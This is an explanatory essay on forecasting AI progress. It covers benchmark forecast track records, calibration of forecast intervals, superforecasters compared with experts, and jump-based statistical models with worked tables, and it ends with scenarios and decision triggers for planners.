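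However, a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model able to solve 14 per cent of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. If five models of that ability took the test and their results were independent, at least one would score that high about one time in five. The panel was asked to forecast the record score, but its forecast may have been closer to the models' ability than to the record.

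In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters what METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours at the time. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos. More than seven months of the year remained, so the final figure will probably be above both medians.

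The experts' forecast implies a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. With the four-month doubling time of more recent estimates, the same calculation gives 6.4 hours by December. For eight-hour tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, AI would reach eight hours in October 2026 if the doubling time is four months, or in early 2027 if it is seven. Both medians therefore imply that progress will soon slow a great deal, which the next year or so should test.

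### Forecasts that were too fast

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey for which the median forecast was too high. In all of Epoch AI's runs, the models together had solved only 87 per cent of the problems at least once, so a forecast of 88 per cent required one model to solve more problems than all of them combined. Some forecasters had reasonably argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and that companies train hard for this test.

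Some well-known individuals missed by more. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public statements about that year, rates this as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, but none did that year. Musk's claim is hard to grade because AI's abilities are so uneven. McLau's prediction clearly failed, but one failure at 60 per cent is weak evidence about his judgement.

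The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and improving very quickly. They later judged that the world had moved more slowly than the scenario. At least one of them, Eli Lifland, had expected this, as his median date for AGI was around 2031. The group had not concluded that progress was fading, and in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, it moved its dates slightly earlier again.

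Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and 2026, while test scores kept rising. In late July 2026, the median was August 2028. Over a longer period, Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved much further in the opposite direction, from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues.

A forecast date can move later even if no one has become less impressed with AI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to each year from 2026 to 2030, so the median is the middle of 2028. If 2026 passes without the event and nothing else changes, the median moves to the end of 2028. The Metaculus question also requires an AI to pass a Turing test and play an old Atari game, so higher mathematics or coding scores may not bring the date closer.

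### Whether the intervals were too narrow or too low

A forecast interval can miss the result because it is centred in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent interval of the right width but centred one standard deviation too low contains the result 74 per cent of the time, and nearly all the results it misses fall above it. An interval with the right centre but half the proper width contains the result 59 per cent of the time, and the results it misses fall above and below it equally often.

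In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results fell above the forecast intervals, which suggests that the forecasts were centred too low. The other two fell inside the intervals but well away from the middle, one high and one low, so the intervals were probably too narrow as well. Four results are too few to show clearly how much each fault contributed.

The 2022 tournament gives better evidence that the centre of the forecasts mattered more than their width. AI experts gave narrower intervals than superforecasters but still did better, because their intervals were centred higher. Before the 2024 results were known, Steinhardt checked both groups against Metaculus's forecasts of August 2023, which were made with an extra year of information. A result should exceed the 95th percentile of a well-calibrated forecast 5 per cent of the time. Metaculus put the chance of exceeding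 the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 25 per cent on MATH and 50 per cent on MMLU. For the experts, the chances were 15 and 30 per cent.

By 2025, the intervals given by the AI Digest's forecasters were about the right width on benchmarks. Across the five tests, 81 per cent of their 684 intervals contained the result, close to the target of 80. (The share for OSWorld may be based on an earlier result of 66.3 per cent, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6.) But everyone was predicting the same five scores. If two more of the tests had jumped the way MATH did in 2022, hundreds of intervals would have failed together. Intervals did fail together in this way on the revenue question, so an average of 81 per cent on the benchmarks guarantees little about the next question.

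### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on all four AI questions in the 2022 table. But across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields.

The specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the two results may offset each other. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from optimism about their own field, which happened to be justified in this period.

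Some of the difference may also come from timing. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at only 55 per cent, just above what Minerva scored in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have heard about Minerva before they answered. At least one participant avoided the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

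Specialists don't always expect faster progress than other forecasters do. In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' predicted date for the eight-hour task was two years earlier than the experts'. Steinhardt noticed that the machine learning researchers he talked to informally in 2021 and 2022 had underestimated progress even more than his paid forecasters had. He concluded that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and have some money at stake.

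Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two groups. Taking the median of the tournament's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of individual participants' accuracy, while the best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations.

### What forecasters did after a surprise

Forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but sometimes too far. After Minerva, the crowd's median forecast on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3 per cent for June 2023, with half of the probability between 70.7 and 79.5. The result was 69.6, a little below that range, so forecasters who had been watching the benchmark closely were now slightly too optimistic.

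In the 2022 tournament, a warning from an earlier contest did not raise forecasts enough. One forecaster cited Steinhardt's contest, where the result was 50.3 per cent against a predicted 12.7, as a reason not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts between the first stage and the last, but still gave the eventual result less than a one in ten chance.

Forecasts for FrontierMath were similarly corrected within weeks. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the final result before o3 and about 10 per cent above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer, who had expected a score clearly above 50 per cent, also thinks he gave o3 too much weight.

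The panel's views on larger questions have changed more gradually. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI researchers' forecasts have changed faster. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. A forecast that changes this much in a year is not precise to within a few years, even if one of the two dates turns out to be close.

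It is harder to show that forecasters carry lessons from one benchmark to the next. The 2025 panel underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro three years after Minerva, when it was widely known that MATH and MMLU scores had risen faster than expected. The AI Digest's forecasters did well on several tests that were new to them, but they were different people from the panel and had a stronger interest in fast AI progress.

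### How many independent results there are

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The contests and panels here cover twelve tests with known results. Ten results were higher than the first central forecast (or, for the Olympiad, earlier). The other two, for the altered images of 2022 and SWE-bench Verified, were lower. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least ten of the twelve would be too low about 2 per cent of the time.

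That calculation assumes the twelve results are independent, but one improvement in language models can raise several of the scores at once. If the twelve results amount to only five independent ones, all five would land above the forecast by chance 3 per cent of the time, and at least four would 19 per cent of the time. RE-Bench and FrontierMath were also so close to the forecast that they barely count as surprises.

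The same problem affects comparisons between groups. On the tournament's four AI questions, the probabilities the experts gave to the actual outcomes multiply to about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If the four results are treated as independent, they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise about language models, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which question is used to represent them.

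The choice of questions also biases the record towards forecasts that are too low. Contest organisers prefer tests that AI still does badly on, because a benchmark at 98 per cent is boring to forecast, and a score near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. Organisers also like tests that companies are working on. In Steinhardt's contest, the only test where AI scored lower than forecast was recognising altered images, which got less attention from companies. A contest made up of neglected benchmarks might have produced forecasts that were too high.

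An earlier tournament had a wider range of questions, though it is not much use for judging whether forecasts were too high or too low. Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress, ran it from December 2018 to December 2019, with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions resolved by then. This is better than guessing, since always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Always giving the right answer about 62 per cent would score 0.146. But many of the tournament's questions were still open, and those that resolve within a year are often the easier ones.

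### Predictions by formula

The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of all forecasters showed weak signs of beating the "no change" rule but did not beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions, including many about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that barely moved, so it doesn't show how the rules did on MATH or the Olympiad.

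OpenAI's prediction of a GPT-4 coding score is the best-known case of a formula that worked on a language model before anyone could know the answer. The test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and OpenAI made the prediction from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its technical report on GPT-4 gives the formula as

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and the constants α and k are estimated from the small models' results. Suppose a model with a thousandth of the large model's compute solves a typical problem 10 per cent of the time, so that −ln(pass rate) is 2.30. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this by 0.70, three increases reduce it to 0.79, a pass rate of 45 per cent. With a factor of 0.65 or 0.75 instead, the predicted pass rate is 53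 or 38 per cent. An accurate forecast therefore requires estimating the factor quite precisely from the small models.

OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 came close, but OpenAI had chosen favourable conditions. It left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to give a usable pass rate. Even so, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method also predicts a score for a given amount of compute rather than for a date. OpenAI knew how much compute it would use, but outsiders usually don't, and they also can't tell whether the company has changed its training method in the meantime.

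Formulas that predict a model's score from its scores on other benchmarks don't require compute figures. For example, Ho and colleagues fitted a line from Epoch's index to METR's time horizons, and it predicted the horizons of models they had left out of the fit. Such formulas can fill in a missing score for a model already tested on other benchmarks. To predict a future model's horizon, though, a forecaster first has to predict its score on the index, and any error in that score carries over to the horizon.

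None of these methods would have helped much in forecasting MATH scores in 2021. Only a couple of models had taken the test, all with low scores, so there was no trend to extend. The rise to 50 per cent came from a model that Google had trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and nobody could have predicted that from the low scores of general-purpose models.

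## How to forecast when scores can jump

Forecasters can't know when the next jump like Minerva's on MATH will come, but they can estimate how often jumps happen and how large they are, and include them in the forecast. This takes six steps: stating exactly what the forecast is about, choosing a test with room above the current score, fitting several curves, adding jumps, backtesting the result, and publishing probabilities for several dates.

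### Stating the forecast

People could later dispute whether the forecast "AI will score 145 within a year" came true. A better forecast would be "By 31 December 2027, a publicly released AI system will score above 145 on version 2 of the test, averaged over seven runs, with the organiser's standard harness and at most a million tokens per run." The choice of harness alone made a 37-point difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sets similar conditions when it measures the trend in hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI tracks the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability when allowed up to 2.5 million tokens.

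The organiser may replace version 2 before the deadline, so the forecast also needs a rule for converting scores. Costa recommends testing the same panel of open-weight models repeatedly, which is possible because nobody can withdraw or alter a downloaded copy. If the panel averages 100 on version 2 and 106 on version 3, and the gap is about the same for weak and strong models, the threshold moves from 145 to 151.

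Costa's audit of forecasting data ends with a list of what a dated forecast should report:

- the target, and the systems or tasks it covers
- the version of the test, the history of its questions, and the method for linking old scores to new ones
- the exact model, harness, tools, grader and computing budget
- the data behind the trend, and an explanation of what is missing from them
- the origin of the scores, how far their sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has replicated them
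- a backtest whose rules the forecaster fixed beforehand

Few published forecasts include all of this, though most of it would fit in a paragraph. Without the third item, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more computing power.

A test with a low ceiling hides jumps. Help Net Security reports that the latest models are starting to exceed the limits of AISI's hacking tests. A latent ability scale has more room, because harder benchmarks can extend it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks on their scale were still well beyond the best models of late 2025. They thought they had probably overestimated that distance, because hardly any model had done well on those benchmarks, and it is difficult to judge how hard a test is from scores near zero.

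### A smooth trend and a trend with jumps

In a hypothetical example, the best score on a test with no ceiling is now 125. A straight line through past scores rises by 20 points a year, so it predicts 145 a year from now. The error in the prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. This smooth forecast gives a 0.6 per cent chance of a score above 165 and a 3 per cent chance of one below 130.

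Other curves may fit the past scores about as well as a straight line. Suppose the forecaster gives half the weight to the straight line, a quarter to a curve that slows down and gains only 10 points, and a quarter to one that speeds up and gains 30. The average prediction is still 145, but the chance of exceeding 165 rises to 3 per cent and the chance of staying below 130 rises to 8 per cent.

Weights like these help show where forecasters disagree. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a 10 or 15 per cent chance that METR's time horizon will soon start doubling twice as fast as he expects because the growth itself accelerates. He puts Daniel Kokotajlo's figure at about 35 per cent, a difference that can remain even if both accept the same past data.

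All three curves are smooth, so none of them allows for a sudden jump. A jump forecast for the same test could assume steady growth of 10 points a year plus jumps of 20 points that arrive at random, on average one every two years. The score after t years is then

125 + 10t + 20N + error

where N is the number of jumps. If jumps arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, N follows the Poisson distribution:

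P(N = k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

With λ = 0.5, jumps add an average of 10 points a year, so this forecast also averages 145 after one year. The table breaks the forecast down by number of jumps.

| Jumps in the year | Chance | Central score | Chance of exceeding 165 | Chance of staying below 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 135 | almost 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 30% | 155 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 175 | 89% | almost 0 |
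| 3 or more | 1% | 195 or more | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Overall | 100% | – | 11% | 16% |

The score is 18 times as likely to exceed 165 as it is under the smooth forecast, and 5 times as likely to stay below 130. Both extremes are more likely because jumps supply half of the average growth but don't happen every year. In six years out of ten there is no jump, and the score gains only about 10 points. In the other years it gains 30 or more. The variance of the jumps is λ × 20² = 200. Adding this to 8² = 64 gives a total variance of 264, or a standard deviation of about 16 points instead of 8.

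The forecaster should first remove past jumps from the data, fit the slower slope, and then add jumps back at their average rate. A common mistake is to add jumps to the full slope of 20, which counts past jumps twice if they helped to produce that slope. With this mistake, the average prediction becomes 155, the chance of exceeding 165 becomes 25 per cent, and the chance of staying below 130 falls to 2 per cent.

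### How little we know about the jump rate

A forecaster who has seen one jump in two years may reasonably use a rate of one every two years. But the 95 per cent interval around that estimate runs from about one jump every 79 years to nearly three a year. Even a much smaller error in the rate matters:

| Average rate of jumps | Chance of exceeding 165 | Chance of staying below 130 |
|---|---|---|
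| one every four years | 4% | 21% |
| one every two years | 11% | 16% |
| one a year | 28% | 10% |

A related problem arises with events that have never happened. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which Epoch AI has explained with diagrams, treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The same idea works for jumps. If every value of the unknown chance seems equally likely at the start, the probability of a jump next year is

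(years with a jump + 1) / (years observed + 2)

One such year out of two gives a probability of 50 per cent, one out of four gives 33 per cent, and none out of four gives 17 per cent. With so few years of data, the starting assumption still strongly affects the result. With no data, the formula gives 50 per cent, which would be far too high for most technologies.

Uncertainty about the rate of jumps matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that jumps occur once every four years on average and a one-third chance that they occur once a year, so the expected rate is still one every two years. This uncertainty raises the standard deviation that jumps contribute from 14 to 16 points over one year, and from 24 to 32 over three. Good and bad luck partly cancel from year to year, but an error in the rate biases the forecast in the same direction every year.

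### Backtesting and publishing

A forecaster can backtest forecasts that give probabilities by comparing the probability each one gave to the actual result. If the score had reached 145 after a year, the smooth forecast would have given that result 2.4 times the probability that the jump forecast did. If it had reached 165, the jump forecast would have given it 4 times the probability that the smooth forecast did. After one year of each kind, the combined ratio would favor the jump forecast by only 1.7 to 1 (4 ÷ 2.4).

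A real backtest covers few separate years, so it can expose a very bad forecast but can seldom show which of two decent ones is better. Publishing a mixture of forecasts is therefore sensible. The table gives the chance that the record has passed 145 by each date, assuming for simplicity that the error stays at 8 points.

| Time from now | Smooth forecast | Jump forecast | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
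| 6 months | 11% | 19% | 15% |
| 12 months | 50% | 43% | 46% |
| 18 months | 89% | 64% | 77% |
| 24 months | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 36 months | almost 100% | 98% | 99% |

Publishing only median dates would hide how much the two forecasts differ. The medians are close, at 12 months for the smooth forecast and 14 for the jump forecast. But the jump forecast gives nearly twice the chance of a crossing within six months, and a 19 per cent chance that the wait lasts more than two years, compared with less than 1 per cent on the smooth forecast.

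Greenblatt's revision shows why it helps to give probabilities for several dates. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by the start of 2033. In August, after GPT-5 came out, he lowered these to about 15 and 45 per cent. The probability for the earlier date fell more. A single median would have moved a little past 2033, but it would not have shown that he now thought very early dates were roughly half as likely.

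His reason also involves jumps. AI would have to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028 to be on course for the early date. He calculated that time horizons would need to double every 96 days for that to happen, but he expected them to double about every 170 days. He concluded that most of the ways to reach full automation before 2028 involve a breakthrough that departs from the trend. A forecast that excludes jumps would therefore give those early dates almost no chance.

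### Updating after a jump

Suppose the record on the imagined test jumps from 125 to 145 with a single release. The jump could be an artefact of leaked answers or a change in the testing. It could be a lasting gain, after which progress continues at the old rate of 10 points a year. Or it could be the start of faster progress, say 20 points a year.

The forecaster starts with a 30 per cent chance that the jump is an artefact, a 50 per cent chance that it is lasting and scores continue to rise at the old rate, and a 20 per cent chance that it is lasting and scores rise faster afterwards. A private test then shows the same jump. The chance of this result is 0.1 if the jump is an artefact and 0.8 if it is real, whatever the later rate. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result under that explanation, then divides each product by their total so that the new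 probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the private result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Lasting rise, old rate | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Faster rate | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 27% |

The private test nearly rules out an artefact, but the odds between a lasting rise and a faster rate remain 2.5 to 1 because both predict the same private result.

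The result depends on what kind of artefact the forecaster suspects. A rise on secret questions is good evidence against leaked answers, but poor evidence against a change of harness if the testers used the new harness on the private test too. The chance that an artefact would produce the same private rise might then be 0.7 instead of 0.1, so the probability of an artefact would fall only from 30 to 27 per cent. To check for a harness effect, the testers would have to run an older model with the new harness.

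Telling a lasting rise from a faster rate requires later releases. If the record gains 20 points in the next year, and the error in the gain is 8 points, the evidence favours the faster rate by 2.2 to 1. Combined with the earlier odds of 2.5 to 1 for the old rate, this makes the two rates about equally likely. If the record gains 40 points in two years, the evidence favours the faster rate by 23 to 1, and the overall odds become 9 to 1 in its favour.

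After one year, the record should be around 155 at the old rate and 165 at the faster one, a difference of only 10 points. After three years the difference is 30 points, with 175 at the old rate and 205 at the faster one. A forecaster can therefore publish a fairly useful one-year forecast soon after a jump, but the three-year forecast has to stay wide until more models come out.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI reported this in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and said it was unclear whether the two models' results were part of a new, faster trend.

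According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos and was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences. Because the two models come from different companies, an error peculiar to one model is now an unlikely explanation for the results. A fault in AISI's tests could still affect both models, and neither result shows how fast the next models will improve.

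Greenblatt faced the same choice with METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He noted that a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress at close to the older rate, would also fit the data. He forecast a doubling time of 170 days, which implies a gain of a third in ten weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was 2.5 times as long. That rise is evidence against a return to the old rate, but it comes from one pair of models, and another jump would also explain it.

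### Early indicators and independent measures

An automatic alarm could help detect faster progress. The one Ho and colleagues built detected a simulated doubling of the pace within two or three months when noise was moderate. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half to four times the usual level. The rate of false alarms averaged 38 per cent and ranged from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

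Suppose the alarm catches 90 per cent of real accelerations, and the forecaster had given a 20 per cent chance that one was under way. After the alarm goes off, that chance is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%

This is enough reason to look more closely, but not enough to double the slope in a published forecast. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

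Researchers inside AI companies may notice a change before it appears in test scores, and Sarma and colleagues suggest asking them how much AI helps with their work, though the researchers' answers may be wrong. In a METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI tools from early 2025 had made them 20 per cent faster, when they had become 19 per cent slower. Logs of completed work would be better evidence, but the companies keep these private.

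Other tests can also give early warning of a jump. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a jump in programming scores is a reason to expect one in hacking scores. The two results are then also less useful as independent confirmation, because an improvement or a testing fault that affects one may affect the other.

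In the private-test example, a second private test that also showed the rise would reduce the chance of an artefact from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If both tests used the same harness and the same style of question, the chance might hardly change. Independent evidence is scarce. The main quantitative results in Costa's audit come from 16 sources, but METR supplies so many of the results that, on a standard measure of concentration, the 16 are equivalent to fewer than two sources of equal size.

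### Scenarios

Some forecasters describe several possible futures instead of giving probabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Progress | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| stalls | tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and much human support | speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
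| slows | useful assistance with longer work, but little learning of new skills | discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| continues | many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| accelerates | cognitive work at or above human level | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report calls all four cases plausible and says experts have little consensus on which is most likely. A planner can use the table to check whether a plan would still work in each case. For example, a hospital that buys a system on the assumption that progress will continue could ask what the purchase would be worth if progress stalls.

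But four scenarios without probabilities can make readers think each has a one in four chance. The scenarios also go out of date quickly. The stall begins after 2025, but models have improved a good deal since then, so a stall would now have to start later and from a higher level. Bengio and colleagues also expected that, if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks of several hours with 80 per cent reliability by 2027. METR measured a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out.

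The jump forecast avoids part of the problem because it assigns probabilities to scenarios with no jump, one jump and two jumps. For larger questions, forecasters can make the probability conditional on an event. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether AI could make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, while superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Estimates (presumably the superforecasters', since the experts' was already higher) rose to 18 per cent if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. A planner can see from this which result to watch for and roughly how much it should change the forecast.

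### Decisions triggered by results

A planner can decide to act when AI reaches a certain score rather than on a certain date. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for reviewing plans include AI automating most of the work in more than half of AI research.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a safeguard must be ready before the record passes 165, takes nine months to build, and work on it starts when the record reaches 145. On the smooth forecast, the record is at 160 when the safeguard is finished, so the plan works. On the jump forecast, a single jump is enough to pass 165 too early. Leaving measurement error aside, the chance of at least one jump in nine months is

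1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.75) = 31%

If the planner starts at 125 instead of 145, two jumps would have to arrive within the nine months, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. But the planner may then build the safeguard years before anyone needs it.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and maxed out benchmarks that their makers expected to last for years, and none of these results alone changed policy much. People disagree about what a new result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a fair objection to a rule such as "ban the model at 145". It applies less to a rule such as "hold a review within 30 days", which requires people to look at the evidence but leaves the conclusion open.

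They also suggest matching the trigger to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in employment and wages, but governments need years to set up retraining and unemployment schemes, so they have to build these in advance even if they don't yet spend the money.

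If the fastest forecasts are right, there may be too little time between a trigger and its consequence for any of this. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people may then have to make some of the most important decisions before the evidence is available.

### Whether to give long-range dates at all

Some researchers think forecasters shouldn't give dates for distant goals such as AGI. Their main argument, which Sarma and colleagues set out, is that AGI isn't a single level that a trend could reach. A system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 per cent involve. Researchers may also disagree about what would count as evidence, in which case more data won't settle the dispute.

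Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues themselves rate specific dates as low in robustness and trends in computing power and investment as high.

They reply that people have to make decisions in the meantime, and every decision depends on some estimate. Suppose preparing for a score above 165 costs £1 million, and being unprepared when it happens costs £10 million. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of such a score is greater than 10 per cent. A planner should therefore wait under the smooth forecast, which gives a chance of 0.6 per cent, but prepare under the jump forecast, which gives 11 per cent. Someone who refuses to give a number and does nothing is, in effect, acting as if the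 chance were below 10 per cent.

Nobody can avoid making an estimate, but that doesn't make the estimate any better. If jumps come every four years instead of every two, the chance is 4 per cent and the planner should wait after all, and two years of data aren't enough to distinguish those rates. A ten-year forecast is far more uncertain. If a forecaster answers only "June 2034", the planner can't see how uncertain that date is.

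Many decisions don't need a precise estimate. If being unprepared would cost £100 million rather than £10 million, preparing is worthwhile at any chance above 1 per cent, and all three jump rates give a chance of at least 4 per cent. If it would cost only £2 million, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent, and all three rates give a chance well below that. The planner needs a better estimate of the jump rate only when the cost of being unprepared falls between these two amounts.
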